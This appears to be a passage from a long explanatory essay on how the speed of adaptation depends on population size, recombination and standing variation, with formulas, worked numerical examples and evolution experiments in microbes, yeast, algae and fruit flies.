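The lead q follows from how long the mean needs to catch up. A new class has to grow from about 1/s members to about N, a factor of Ns, before it makes up the bulk of the population. Meanwhile the front takes about q more steps. The class grows by a factor of about s/U during the first of these, but its advantage shrinks to nothing as the mean catches up, so its average growth per step is only half as much on a logarithmic scale. Over q steps this comes to (q/2) ln(s/U), which has to equal ln(Ns). The lead is therefore

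q = 2 ln(Ns) / ln(s/U).

Putting this into the speed of the front, s/τ, gives

v = s² [2 ln(Ns) − ln(s/U)] / [ln(s/U)]².

Population size enters only through ln(Ns), which represents the time selection needs to turn a new class into the majority. The term ln(s/U) represents the time the front needs to produce its next mutation, and the subtraction is there because that mutation comes from the class one step behind. Desai and Fisher also give a rougher estimate without the subtraction, 2s² ln(Ns)/[ln(s/U)]².

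A larger population therefore speeds adaptation indirectly. Most of its extra mutations occur in the bulk of the population, whose lineages will die out. But selection takes longer to shift the mean of a larger population, so the front has more time to get ahead, and individuals further ahead of the mean multiply faster.

### From a million to a hundred million

In the example, ln(s/U) is 6.9. For a population of one million, ln(Ns) is 9.2, so the lead is 2.7 mutations and a step takes 414 generations. For a population of 100 million, ln(Ns) is 13.8, so the lead is 4 mutations and a step takes 230 generations. A hundredfold increase in population raises the speed by a factor of 1.8.

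| Population | Beneficial mutations per generation | Generations per 1% step | Gain per generation | Mutations per step that would have survived early loss if alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 5,000 | 0.0002% | 1 |
| 1 million | 10 | 414 | 0.0024% | 83 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 230 | 0.0043% | 4,600 |
| 1 trillion | 10 million | 122 | 0.0082% | 24 million |

(The row for 1,000 individuals uses the linear rule, the others the Desai-Fisher formula.)

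The factor of 1.8 is approximate because the formula assumes that both logarithms are large, and here they are only moderately large. The rougher estimate gives 1.5. Krug presents a formula covering both the linear and the logarithmic regimes, which gives about 1.7. All three are far below the factor of 100 that the linear rule predicts.

Population size and mutation rate are also no longer interchangeable. In the linear regime only their product matters, so doubling either one doubles the speed. Under the Desai-Fisher formula, doubling a population of a million increases the speed by 12%, doubling the rate of beneficial mutations increases it by 31%, and doubling the benefit of each mutation multiplies it by 3.5.

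Variation in the size of the benefits speeds up adaptation even more. With the same average benefit of 1% and the same mutation rate, a population of a million gains 0.027% in fitness per generation in Wilke's theory of exponentially distributed benefits, and 0.0024% in the theory of equal benefits. The population with equal benefits would need more than 10³¹ individuals to make up this elevenfold difference. Wilke's figure leaves out lineages that gain a second mutation while they are spreading, so if anything the comparison understates the difference.

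Researchers disagree about how useful the Gerrish-Lenski approach is. Rouzine and colleagues think it describes only a narrow range of population sizes between the linear regime and the travelling wave. But in simulations by Park and colleagues, it remained remarkably accurate well beyond the linear regime when benefits varied widely. They differ partly because Rouzine and colleagues assume that every mutation has the same effect. Neher's analysis could reconcile the two views by showing how adaptation depends on the distribution of benefits. If large benefits are rarer than in an exponential distribution, populations adapt in many small steps, while if they are more common, single large mutations dominate. In the exponential case, most progress comes from mutations with large benefits in individuals that were already fairly fit.

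Real populations seem to be somewhere in the middle. Neher cites work on influenza in which a few mutations together, rather than a single one, carried a strain to fixation. In evolution experiments, a moderate number of mutations with large effects account for most of the adaptation, but the genome in which a mutation arises also matters.

In a travelling wave, lineages can get ahead by collecting more mutations even when all benefits are equal, and speed keeps rising with the logarithm of N. This makes it unlikely that speed would reach a limit without large benefits, although Wilke expected that it probably would. Park and colleagues argue that, for a given average benefit, speed should be lowest when all benefits are equal. If so, speed rises at least logarithmically for other distributions too, until populations become unrealistically large.

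### How large is infinite?

Speed does have a limit in Park and colleagues' model with equal benefits. Generations are separate, and each offspring acquires at most one new mutation. In an infinite population, some offspring of the fittest individuals always mutate and chance eliminates nobody, so the front advances by one mutation per generation and the mean follows at the same pace. The speed is then s, or 1% per generation in our example, whatever the mutation rate.

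The mutation rate still determines how far the mean trails behind the front. The distance is ln(1/U)/s, about 1,150 mutations here. The number of mutations per individual follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1/s, so the fraction of the population at the front is about e^(−(ln U)²/(2s)). For the infinite-population result to apply, at least one individual has to be there, which requires a population of

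N = e^((ln U)²/(2s)).

With benefits of 2% and the same mutation rate, the formula gives about 10¹⁴³⁹ individuals, and an exact numerical calculation gives 2 × 10¹⁴⁷⁷. With benefits of 1%, the formula gives about 10²⁸⁷⁸. An average bacterial species has about 10²¹ individuals.

Even this limit depends on the model. If generations overlap, a lineage can pick up several mutations within one average generation time, and speed continues to rise with ln N. The limit also disappears if the benefits of mutations follow an exponential distribution, because a large enough population will produce a mutation of any size.

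Park and colleagues simulated the case of equal benefits for populations of up to 10³⁰⁰ by treating the larger classes as continuous quantities. A refined formula by Rouzine, Brunet and Wilke fitted the simulations best at the largest sizes. In this formula, speed grows slightly more slowly than ln N when N is very large, but even these simulations were not enough to determine whether that difference from ln N is right.

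Geography can limit the speed at much smaller population sizes. All these models assume that every individual competes with every other, as in a shaken flask. In a colony growing on a plate, a successful clone can expand only along its edge. Krug explains that the time to fixation then grows with the length of the habitat, or with the square root of N if the habitat is flat. A clone takes ten times as long to take over a colony 100 times as large, and competition between clones gets worse. The speed approaches a finite limit as the habitat grows.

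### Experiments on population size and mutation rate

Arjan de Visser and colleagues ran one of the main tests in 1999, using *E. coli*. Over 1,000 generations, they compared two population sizes and three mutation rates, each spanning about two orders of magnitude. Wilke reports that the speed of adaptation did not increase in proportion to either population size or mutation rate. Except at the lowest mutation rate, it changed very little, and the results looked more like a hard limit than a slow logarithmic rise.

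Wilke gives two reasons to doubt that de Visser and colleagues' results show a limit on speed. The researchers plotted speed against the product of population size and mutation rate, but under clonal interference this product does not determine the speed. The large populations also seem to have used up some of the available improvements, because their adaptation slowed considerably after about 500 generations. At 200 generations, before this slowdown, fitness depended strongly on the mutation rate in the small populations and weakly in the large ones, as the theory predicts.

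The results are also limited as a test of the logarithm. If two populations both have strong interference, theory predicts that the one 100 times larger will adapt only about twice as fast, which is hard to distinguish from no difference with only two population sizes. If a step takes several hundred generations, as in the example above, only a few steps fit into 1,000 generations. A culture that starts from a single clone also has no lead at first, so its early progress may differ from the steady speed in the formulas.

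Also in 1999, Rosario Miralles and colleagues varied population size in vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock. A curve that levels off fitted their data better than a straight line. But Wilke points out that the measured speeds never reached a plateau, and he thinks a logarithm might fit equally well. The number of virus particles per host cell also changed along with population size. Particles that share a cell interact, which could slow adaptation even without clonal interference. Neher concludes that experiments can hardly distinguish a speed limit from diminishing returns.

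Another test measures the benefits of the mutations that fix. If the benefits of new mutations are exponentially distributed and mutations fix independently, those that fix should have on average twice the benefit of new mutations, because mutations with larger benefits more often escape early loss. Clonal interference should raise that average further. Daniel Rozen and colleagues measured the first mutations to fix in *E. coli* populations with an effective size of 33 million. According to Wilke, they estimated the average benefit of new mutations at 2.4%, and the mutations that fixed were clearly more than twice as beneficial. The distribution of their benefits also matched the theory well. This is good evidence for interference, although the 2.4% estimate itself comes from fitting the theory to the data.

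Desai, Fisher and Murray (2007), in *The Speed of Evolution and Maintenance of Variation in Asexual Populations*, used baker's yeast to test the idea that lineages pick up several mutations before any one becomes fixed. Their theory predicts that the variation in fitness and the speed of evolution rise with the logarithms of population size and mutation rate. Neher cites their experiment as evidence that many clones of different fitness coexist in such cultures, giving the broad distribution that the travelling wave requires. He also cites later work in yeast which found that the fate of a new mutation depends mainly on the genome in which it arises, an effect that the Gerrish-Lenski theory leaves out.

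Experiments that raise the mutation rate increase harmful mutations as well as beneficial ones. In Wilke's theory, beneficial mutations can succeed only in genomes free of harmful ones. If a harmful mutation typically reduces fitness by 5%, 45% of the population is free of them at a total rate of 0.04 mutations per genome, but only 0.03% at a rate of 0.4. The predicted number of fixations peaks at a rate of 0.05. In Wilke's simulations at a rate of 0.4, populations of 10,000 and 100,000 lost fitness. *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli* (2018) compared bacterial strains with four different mutation rates and found that high rates also hold back adaptation in living populations.

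### How far Yudkowsky's logarithm holds

Yudkowsky's guess of a logarithmic curve was good for large asexual populations in well-mixed surroundings. Both main theories give a logarithmic rise in speed over the range of realistic population sizes, and the experiments are at least compatible with this. The guess fails for small populations, where speed is proportional to population size.

His reason was only partly right. Keeping the best of N exponential draws is close to what happens in the Gerrish-Lenski theory, where the winner is roughly the best mutation to arise during one takeover of the population. But the logarithm also appears in Desai and Fisher's model, where all beneficial mutations have the same effect, so more draws can't produce a better one. It appears there because lineages grow exponentially, so the time they need to grow by a factor of Ns is proportional to ln(Ns).

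The benefits of mutations also may not follow an exponential distribution. Krug describes measurements of 48 mutations that make a bacterial enzyme better at resisting an antibiotic, and their benefits suggested a heavier tail. With a heavier tail, the benefit of the best mutation, and probably the speed, would grow faster than the logarithm of population size.

Yudkowsky's claim that speed stops rising once the population has thoroughly explored its neighbourhood is less well supported. In the earlier example of copying errors, populations of about 100 million or more mostly repeat the same errors, yet the Desai-Fisher formula gives a trillion individuals nearly twice the speed of 100 million. The larger population has few new single mutations to discover, but its front is further ahead and finds combinations of mutations several steps away. This assumes that such combinations are always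 available. If improvements run out, speed will fall for that separate reason.

The simple expression a ln N also understates the percentage gain in speed from a larger population. For doubling a population of a million, it gave a 5% gain, while the Desai-Fisher formula gives 12% and Wilke's approximation for exponentially distributed benefits gives about 19%. In both, speed rises by a roughly constant amount per doubling, but the percentage gain is larger because the starting speed is lower than a ln N implies.

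The linear regime also changes the earlier, absurd result that a population of three makes the best use of a fixed number of births. As long as mutations fix one at a time, the total number of beneficial mutations fixed is proportional to N times T, so it makes no difference whether the births go into a larger population or more generations. Small populations have an advantage only once interference begins. With ten billion births, a population of 1,000 lasts ten million generations and accumulates about 2,000 beneficial mutations in our example, while a population of a million lasts 10,000 generations and accumulates about 24. These figures ignore harmful mutations, which small populations are worse at removing, and assume there are 2,000 equally good improvements to find.

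## How recombination changes the return on a larger population

A large asexual population loses most of its beneficial mutations. In the running example (a 1% benefit and one beneficial mutation per 100,000 genomes), a population of 100 million keeps only one of about every 4,600 mutations that would have survived early loss on their own. Recombination lets it keep many of the others. The speed of adaptation then stays nearly proportional to population size up to much larger sizes, until beneficial mutations on the same chromosome start to interfere with one another.

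### How two mutations come together

Suppose mutation A adds 1% to fitness and mutation B, which arose in a different individual, adds 0.5%. Each has spread to 10% of a population of a million, and every individual has one copy of each gene. Without recombination, an individual can carry both only if one mutation arises again in a carrier of the other. A spreads faster and usually displaces B. If B arises once in 100 million copyings, a new copy that goes on to spread then takes about 10,000 generations to appear.

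If the individuals now mate at random, and the two genes are on different chromosomes, about 2% of matings pair a carrier of A with a carrier of B. A quarter of the offspring from those matings inherit both mutations, so 5,000 individuals in the next generation carry both. Both mutations can then reach fixation, for a total gain of 1.5%.

Recombination can speed up adaptation, which is called the Fisher-Muller effect. Fisher thought the potential gain in speed depended on the number of genes that could recombine freely, according to *The rate of adaptation in large sexual populations with linear chromosomes* (Weissman and Hallatschek, 2013).

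If genes mix thoroughly, a beneficial mutation occurs in both good and bad genomes, so it spreads according to its own advantage. The rule for small asexual populations, v = 2NUs², then also holds for much larger populations that recombine. A population of 1,000 gains almost nothing from recombination, because it rarely has two beneficial mutations spreading at once.

### Why chromosomes set a limit

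Genes on the same chromosome pass to offspring together unless a crossover, an exchange between the two parental chromosomes, occurs between them. If A and B were so close that a crossover separated them only once in 10,000 matings, the matings above would produce one individual with both mutations instead of 5,000.

Geneticists measure such distances in Morgans. A chromosome one Morgan long averages one crossover per reproduction, and a centimorgan is a hundredth of a Morgan. The total map length of the genome, R, is therefore the average number of crossovers per reproduction.

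A mutation on its way to fixation interferes most with new mutations nearby. While it is at a moderate frequency, many new mutations arise on chromosomes that lack it, and they disappear with those chromosomes unless a crossover first moves them onto one that carries it. Neher's review estimates that a mutation with advantage s blocks a stretch of about s Morgans for about 1/s generations. A 1% mutation blocks one centimorgan for 100 generations, while a 10% mutation blocks ten centimorgans for ten generations. Length multiplied by time is the same in both cases, so the number of mutations that can fix per generation depends mainly on the length of the genetic map and hardly at all on the strength of selection.

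Weissman and Barton (2012), in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, turned this into a formula. Let L be the number of beneficial mutations that would fix per generation without interference, which is 2NUs, and let x be the number that actually fix per Morgan. They assumed that the effects of different sweeps (mutations on their way to fixation) simply add up, which reduces a new mutation's chance of success from 2s to 2s(1 − 2x). Without interference, x would be L/R. With it,

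x = (L/R)(1 − 2x).

Solving for x and multiplying by R gives the rate for the whole genome:

L / (1 + 2L/R).

When L is much smaller than R, the rate is close to L and rises in proportion to population size. When L is much larger than R, the rate approaches R/2, or one fixation per centimorgan every 200 generations, regardless of population size, mutation rate or benefit.

In the running example with a single one-Morgan chromosome, interference halves the rate at a population of 2.5 million. Without recombination, mutations begin to compete at a population of about 3,000. The population at which the rate halves is proportional to the map length R, so it is 25 million for a genome with ten times the map length.

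Weissman and Barton describe their model as a best case for adaptation, in which all mutations are beneficial, the supply of them never runs out, and every individual competes with every other. In their simulations, the formula worked well until interference had cut the chance of fixation by about a factor of ten. With stronger interference, the rate kept rising above R/2, but very slowly. R/2 is therefore not a strict limit, partly because interference also slows the spread of common mutations, so they obstruct new ones less.

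### Speed above the limit

Weissman and Hallatschek explain the slow rise by treating the genome as a string of short pieces. Within a piece, crossovers are too rare to separate mutations before they fix or disappear, so each piece evolves like a small asexual genome. Different pieces evolve almost independently. If all benefits are equal, the number of fixations per generation is roughly

R × (2 ln(2Ns) / ln[ln(2Ns) × R/U] − 1).

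The expression depends on the logarithm of population size, as it did in the travelling wave, but the map length R multiplies the whole expression. A longer map contains more pieces, and they can all improve at the same time.

| Population | Fixations per generation without interference (L) | Fixations per generation, one-Morgan chromosome | Gain per generation, one-Morgan chromosome | Gain per generation, no recombination |
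|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |
| 1 million | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.14% | 0.0024% |
| 100 million | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0% | 0.0043% |
| 1 trillion | 200,000 | 2.2 | 2.2% | 0.0082% |

(The third column uses the Weissman-Barton formula for the two smaller populations and the Weissman-Hallatschek formula for the two larger ones.)

In a population of a million, recombination makes adaptation about 60 times as fast. With recombination, doubling that population raises the speed of adaptation by 56%, compared with 12% without it. At 100 million, doubling the population adds only about 9%, while doubling the map length adds about 80%.

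If benefits follow an exponential distribution with average s̄, and L is much larger than R, the speed is about s̄R ln(L/R). Every doubling of the population then adds the same amount to the speed, 0.69 s̄R. Yudkowsky's logarithm, multiplied by the map length, therefore also applies to very large sexual populations, but it would be a poor guide to sexual populations in which mutations rarely interfere.

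Weissman and Hallatschek's result depends on the genome having many places where crossovers can occur. They contrast it with a model by Park and Krug that has only two asexual blocks, with recombination between them. In that model, speed rises only slowly as recombination increases, in some cases over more than three orders of magnitude.

### Occasional sex

Many microbes and plants reproduce asexually most of the time and mate now and then. Neher, Shraiman and Fisher (2011), in *Rate of Adaptation in Large Sexual Populations*, studied populations in which individuals mate at rate r per generation, mostly with genes that reshuffle freely when they do. They found that interference is of minor importance if r exceeds

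2s√(NU).

In our example, that means a population of a million has to mate about once every 16 generations, and a population of 100 million roughly once every generation and a half. A population 100 times as large has to mate ten times as often to keep its linear return.

If mating is much rarer than this, speed grows only with the logarithm of NU, but also with the square of the mating rate, r. An individual whose fitness exceeds the average by more than r can build up a clone faster than mating breaks it apart, and the clones then compete as they would without sex. This keeps the standard deviation of fitness roughly proportional to r. By Fisher's theorem, speed equals the variance in fitness, which helps to explain why it grows with the square of r.

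In the chromosome model, by contrast, speed is roughly proportional to the amount of recombination, because most interference comes from close neighbours on the chromosome instead of from the whole genome. Weissman and Barton think models like that of Neher and colleagues suit bacteria better, since bacteria exchange short stretches of DNA, and that their own better suits organisms that have chromosomes and regularly outcross.

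Weissman and Hallatschek estimate that recombination would begin to speed up adaptation noticeably in baker's yeast, which has about 43 crossovers per mating, if the yeast mated only about once in 25,000 generations. For HIV within a patient, they calculate that the genome behaves like tens of asexual pieces, each a few hundred letters long, though they warn against taking this figure too seriously. The virus therefore seems to recombine enough to benefit but not enough to avoid interference. Weissman and Barton cite an estimate that interference slows HIV's adaptation during chronic infection by a factor of about four.

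### Experiments with algae and yeast

In 2002 Nick Colegrave tested whether sex helps large populations more than small ones, using the single-celled green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*. He let 20 asexual populations adapt to a new growth medium for 250 generations. He varied their size by transferring between 1,000 and a million cells to fresh medium each time, which gave effective population sizes from 15,000 to 5.5 million.

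The larger asexual populations adapted further, but with strongly diminishing returns. Improvement rose as effective population size to the power 0.19, so a population ten times as large improved about 55% more, and improvement tripled across the full 370-fold range of population sizes.

After 150 generations, Colegrave also took samples from populations at three of the five sizes. He put them through eight rounds of sex and let them evolve for another 50 generations alongside asexual controls, all at the same population size. The sexual lines ended up about 10% fitter than their controls on average. The benefit was substantial in lines from the largest populations and close to zero in lines from the smallest, as expected if the large populations had built up competing mutations that sex could combine.

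This is good evidence that sex and population size interact, though the statistical support is modest (P = 0.038). It does not show how speed changes with population size in sexual populations, because size differed only before the sexual rounds. Those rounds came in a burst, and the first mating in each line was with an outside clone.

In *Sex speeds adaptation by altering the dynamics of molecular evolution*, McDonald, Rice and Desai (2016) studied the fate of individual mutations. They evolved six sexual and 12 asexual populations of baker's yeast for about 1,000 generations, each with an effective size of about 100,000 cells. The sexual populations, which mated every 90 generations, adapted significantly faster. In theory, far less frequent mating would be enough to provide a benefit.

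The researchers then sequenced four populations of each kind every 90 generations. In the asexual populations, groups of unrelated mutations rose and fell together, and some groups that had been spreading later died out. Once they were common enough to detect, mutations that change a protein were about as likely to fix as those that do not. In the sexual populations, mutations moved largely independently. Fewer of them fixed, but almost all of those changed a protein. Counting fixed mutations would therefore have wrongly suggested that the asexual populations were adapting faster.

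Many of the extra mutations in the asexual lines spread only because they shared a genome with a beneficial mutation. When McDonald and colleagues measured the effects of individual mutations, they found that some clearly harmful ones had reached fixation this way in asexual populations. They found none in the sexual populations. Sex therefore helped both by combining beneficial mutations and by separating them from harmful ones.

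Experiments differ on whether recombination helps more by combining beneficial mutations or by separating them from harmful ones. Gray and Goddard (2012) evolved yeast for 300 generations with 11 rounds of sex, and emphasize separation in *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations*. *Sex initiates adaptive evolution by recombination between beneficial loci* finds that combining beneficial variants speeds up the earliest stages of adaptation, and suggests that clearing out harmful mutations may become more important later. If so, the findings may differ partly because the experiments examined different stages of adaptation.

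The yeast experiment of McDonald and colleagues used only one population size, so it cannot show how the return on size changes, but one of its controls bears on size. Each sexual line consisted of two subpopulations, so the researchers also ran asexual lines made of two subpopulations, which they mixed every 90 generations. These adapted no faster than asexual lines with a single population. Theory predicts that doubling an asexual population gives only a small advantage, which would have been hard to detect.

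### Comparing species

If more individuals mean more beneficial mutations, species with large populations should accumulate adaptive changes faster. Biologists test this by counting the protein differences between related species. They use the variation within each species to estimate how many of those differences would have accumulated without positive selection, and attribute the rest to adaptation. Dividing the adaptive changes by the number expected for neutral mutations gives a rate called ω_a.

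Without interference, ω_a should equal 2Ns times the fraction of mutations that are beneficial. If that fraction and the typical benefit are the same across species, a species with ten times the population should have ten times the ω_a.

Studies have disagreed about whether such a trend exists. *Is adaptation limited by mutation?* (Rousselle, Simion and colleagues, 2020) estimated ω_a in 50 species from ten distantly related groups of animals. It used genetic diversity as a proxy for population size, since larger populations tend to maintain more neutral variation. Among closely related species, those with more genetic diversity had higher rates of adaptive change. But the relationship depended on the evolutionary timescale, so it can't be extended from close relatives to animals in general.

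The choice of measure can also make adaptation appear faster in larger populations when it isn't. Suppose that for every 100 neutral changes, a large and a small population each fix 10 adaptive protein changes. The large population also fixes 10 protein changes through drift, while the small one fixes 30 because selection there is worse at removing slightly harmful mutations. Adaptive changes then make up half of the protein changes in the large population and a quarter in the small one, although both have the same ω_a.

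Interference is one reason a larger population might not adapt faster, but it is probably not the main one in most animals. Weissman and Barton use estimates of adaptive change in fruit flies to calculate a rate of sweeps well below the level at which they would seriously interfere with each other. They add that this may understate the problem where sweeps cluster in parts of the genome.

The environment could also limit the rate of adaptation. Suppose a change in conditions makes one new mutation useful every 10,000 generations, with a benefit of 1%, and that mutation occurs once in 100 million copyings. A population of a million waits about 5,000 generations for a copy of the mutation that goes on to spread, and a population of 100 million waits about 50. The larger population adapts sooner after each change, but over a million generations both fix about 100 such mutations.

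Species with large populations may also have fewer improvements left to make. Selection in a large population can spread mutations with smaller benefits and is better at removing slightly harmful ones, so over a long period these species may have come closer to the best available design. A smaller fraction of their new mutations may then be beneficial, which could cancel out the advantage of a larger population. This would fit a trend that appears among close relatives, which have had less time to diverge in how near they are to that design, but comparing rates alone cannot show that this is the cause.

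Population size is hard to measure. *Evidence that Adaptation in Drosophila Is Not Limited by Mutation* (Karasov, Messer and Petrov, 2010) examined a gene involved in insecticide resistance in fruit flies. Several resistance variants, some with more than one mutation, had evolved quickly and repeatedly within single populations. This suggests that the effective population size relevant to recent adaptation is at least 100 times the usual estimates, which come from genetic diversity.

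Rare population crashes could explain the gap. If a population of 100 million falls to 10,000 for one generation in every 100, its long-term effective size is only about a million, because the crashes dominate the average. But in the other 99 generations, 100 million individuals are producing beneficial mutations.

Adaptation can distort the estimate further, because each sweep removes neutral diversity around it. Weissman and Barton find that this loss occurs even at rates of adaptation far too low for sweeps to interfere much with each other. Over some range of population sizes, a larger population can even have less diversity than a smaller one because it has more sweeps, so ranking species by diversity may put them in the wrong order of size.

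Even with perfect estimates of population size, the comparison would be open to other explanations, because species with different population sizes may also differ in generation time, recombination and how often their environment changes. And ω_a counts adaptive changes without measuring how much each one improves fitness.

### When recombination breaks up good combinations

The models above assume that a mutation is equally useful in any genome, but some mutations help only in combination with others. Suppose mutations A and B each lower fitness by 1% alone but raise it by 4% together. In an asexual population, an individual with both has about an 8% chance of founding a line that takes over.

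In a sexual population, almost everyone it could mate with has neither mutation. If the genes are on different chromosomes, mating halves the number of individuals with the combination in each generation, which a 4% advantage cannot make up for. In general, a rare combination with advantage s can spread only if

(1 + s)(1 − c) > 1,

where c is the chance that recombination separates the two genes. For an advantage of 4%, c has to be below about 3.8%, so the genes have to be close together on the same chromosome. A larger population produces such combinations more often, but this is of little use if mating destroys nearly all of them.

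Recombination lowers average fitness when it breaks up combinations of alleles that are already common, an effect called recombination load. Colegrave, Kaltz and Bell (2002), in *The Ecology and Genetics of Fitness in Chlamydomonas*, may have observed this after a single episode of sex. The sexual populations of algae were at first less fit than the asexual ones, then fitter, and finally equally fit, so an experiment that stopped early would have suggested that sex was harmful.

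*The Evolution of Sex Is Favoured During Adaptation to New Environments* also reports that sex had substantial short-term costs. The frequency of sex still rose within populations while they were adapting, so its longer-term benefit outweighed those costs. The costs seemed to shrink in the new environment, possibly because the old gene combinations were less valuable there.

Interactions between genes do not always stop a sexual population from using a mutation. In one of McDonald and colleagues' yeast populations, a mutation in the gene *MET2* reached fixation although it was harmful in the ancestor. Other changes had made it beneficial in the evolved genome.

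Neher explains that if interactions are strong and mating is rare, selection can build up the best combinations faster than recombination breaks them apart. The population then condenses into a few very fit clones, and crosses between them produce offspring that do badly. Unless something keeps the clones in balance, one soon takes over, and the others disappear along with their good mutations.

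## How a fixed stock of variation limits the total

In the models of the last two sections, mutation keeps supplying improvements. But a breeder with a closed herd depends at first on the variation already in the herd. Selection uses up this variation by fixing good variants, and drift loses part of it by fixing bad ones. The total improvement depends on how much selection gains before the variation is gone.

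### Robertson's limit

In *A theory of limits in artificial selection*, Robertson (1960) calculated this total for a population of constant size. Each animal carries two copies of every gene, so a population with an effective size of Ne carries 2Ne copies. Two copies picked at random from the next generation have a 1/(2Ne) chance of descending from the same parental copy, which would make them identical. Drift therefore removes, on average, 1/(2Ne) of the genetic variance per generation.

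By the breeder's equation, the response to selection is proportional to the additive genetic variance, as long as the selection intensity and the total variance of the trait stay the same. If the first generation improves by R₁, generation t improves by

R₁ × (1 − 1/(2Ne))^(t − 1).

Adding up all generations gives a total of

2Ne × R₁.

Suppose a geneticist selects fruit flies for more bristles on the abdomen, the effective population size (Ne) is 20, and the first generation gains one bristle. The flies should eventually gain about 40 bristles, and should reach half of that gain after about 28 generations (1.4Ne).

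Robertson also derived the limit from the fate of single genes. Let q be the initial frequency of the favourable variant, and s the difference in fitness between animals with two copies of it and animals with none. If one copy gives half the advantage, the variant's chance of fixation is

u = (1 − e^(−2Ne s q)) / (1 − e^(−2Ne s)).

When Ne s is small, the expected total change in frequency, u − q, is close to Ne s q(1 − q). The change in the first generation is ½ s q(1 − q), so the total response is again 2Ne times the first-generation response.

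Suppose 1,000 genes affect the trait equally, and the better variant of each starts at a frequency of 50%. Without selection, drift would fix about 500 of the better variants and lose the other 500. If Ne s is 0.1, selection raises the number fixed to 525. Selection therefore fixes only 25 of the 500 better variants that drift alone would have lost, and the population permanently loses the other 475.

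A population ten times as large fixes 731 better variants, so its gain is 231, nearly ten times as much. A further fourfold increase in population size only doubles the gain, to 482, because few genes are left to improve. At this size the 2Ne rule predicts a gain of 1,000, twice the maximum possible. The rule works when selection on each gene is weak compared with drift, which requires many genes with small effects.

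The 2Ne rule can also underestimate the total. When favourable variants are rare, selection makes them more common, which at first increases the variance. The total can then approach 4Ne times the first response. It can be higher still for recessive variants, which affect the trait only in animals with two copies. A recessive variant at a frequency of 10% hardly responds at first, and if selection is weak, its total response is about 3.7 times what the rule predicts.

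Rare variants are also the easiest to lose. If a breeder founds a line from a single pair of animals, a variant with a frequency of 5% in the original population has only an 18.5% chance of being among the pair's four copies of the gene. Robertson pointed out that poultry breeders who keep strains in reserve therefore need a larger population for an unselected strain than for a highly selected one, in which the remaining useful variants are probably common.

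### Fast selection or a higher limit

A breeder who keeps fewer parents selects more strictly but also makes the population smaller. Suppose the breeder measures M animals each generation and keeps the best fraction p. The first response is proportional to the selection intensity, i(p). If the effective population size equals the number of parents, pM, the limit is proportional to

M × p × i(p).

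For a normally distributed trait, p × i(p) is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off point. The curve is highest in the middle, so the limit is highest when the breeder keeps half the animals. Robertson credits this result to Dempster (1955).

The table shows what happens if the breeder measures 200 flies per generation. It assumes a standard deviation of 2 bristles and a heritability of 0.5, so each unit of selection intensity adds one bristle.

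| Flies kept | First-generation gain, in bristles | Limit, in bristles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (50%) | 0.8 | 160 |
| 40 (20%) | 1.4 | 112 |
| 20 (10%) | 1.8 | 70 |
| 2 (1%) | 2.7 | 11 |

Keeping the best 1% gives progress 3.3 times as fast at first as keeping the best half, but the limit on total progress is 15 times lower. By generation 14, the line that keeps half has overtaken the other and still has almost all of its progress ahead of it.

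A gain of 160 bristles would require a very large number of useful variants, and a real stock might run out of them long before reaching it. If the population is large enough to fix nearly all its useful variants, stricter selection lowers the limit only a little. In one of Robertson's imaginary populations, measuring 50 animals was enough to make the limit almost independent of the proportion kept. Keeping half is therefore seldom the best practical choice, since most breeders also want results within their working lives.

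Breeders face the same trade-off when they judge animals partly by the records of their relatives. This makes selection more accurate and speeds up progress in the first generations, but Robertson found that it always lowers the limit on total improvement for a given number of animals measured. The loss may be small in a large population.

These calculations assume that the effects of genes add up, that the genes are inherited independently, and that the total variance of the trait stays the same. They also assume that natural selection does not oppose the breeder, that no new mutations arise, and that the effective population size does not depend on how strictly the breeder selects. In fact, strict selection lowers the effective size below the number of animals kept, because offspring of the best parents are more likely to become parents themselves. Robertson thought his theory would be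 more useful for designing and interpreting experiments than for predicting results exactly.

### Spending a fixed number of individuals

Robertson's limit applies to a breeder who can continue indefinitely. *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* addresses how much improvement is possible when the total number of individuals across all generations is fixed at C. It covers the case where all differences are heritable and each individual carries a single copy of every gene, like a string of bits in an evolutionary algorithm.

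With a constant population, the best plan is to keep 27% of each generation. The best population size is 1.21√C, the best number of generations is 0.82√C, and the total gain is

0.57√C

standard deviations of the original population. With 1,000 individuals to spend, this means 38 per generation for 26 generations, with about ten parents each time, and a gain of 18 standard deviations. Doubling the number of individuals increases the gain by only 41%.

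A larger population preserves variation for longer but uses up the 1,000 individuals in fewer generations. It therefore helps to start with a large population and shrink it as the remaining budget falls. The best schedule begins with about 51 individuals, keeps 39% of each generation, and lasts about 40 generations. It gains 28 standard deviations, about 50% more than the best constant plan.

For a fixed number of births, the expression a T ln N, used earlier for Yudkowsky's argument, is largest when the population is tiny, because it places no limit on variation. When variation is limited, a tiny population loses most of it to drift and gains little from further generations. The total gain is then greatest when population size and duration both increase in proportion to √C.

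Simulations with 10,000 equally important genes agreed well with the formulas for the best constant plan when the best population size was below about 50. In larger populations, selection itself used up much of the variation, so the total was lower than predicted. The finite number of improvements in the original population limits the total, but the formula does not include this limit.

### Adding new mutations

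Mutation replaces some of the variation that drift removes. Let V_M be the genetic variance that new mutations add per generation. Since drift removes a fraction 1/(2Ne) of the existing variance, gains and losses balance when the variance is

V_A = 2Ne V_M.

The response to selection then settles at

2Ne × i × V_M / σ

per generation, where σ is the standard deviation of the trait. The steady rate comes from Hill (1982), in *Predictions of response to artificial selection from new mutations*, and an earlier paper of his. One can think of each generation's mutations as a small new stock of variation. By Robertson's rule, this stock eventually yields 2Ne times its first response, and one such stock arrives every generation.

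The total now grows in direct proportion to time, as Yudkowsky expected for constant variance, with a slope proportional to population size instead of its logarithm. Because the rate depends on Ne × i, the long-term rate for a fixed number of animals measured is again highest when half of them are kept. The best proportion to keep is lower if mutations that improve the trait tend to harm survival or fertility.

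It takes a long time for population size to matter. In a population that starts without variation, new variance builds up at nearly the same rate whatever the population size, because drift has little to remove. After T generations, the total response is

(2Ne i V_M / σ) × [T − 2Ne(1 − e^(−T/(2Ne)))].

At the same selection intensity, a population with an effective size of 500 gains only 6% more than one with an effective size of 50 after 20 generations. It gains four times as much after 1,000 generations and nine times as much after 10,000. A breeder who stopped after 20 generations would therefore see little of the larger population's long-term advantage.

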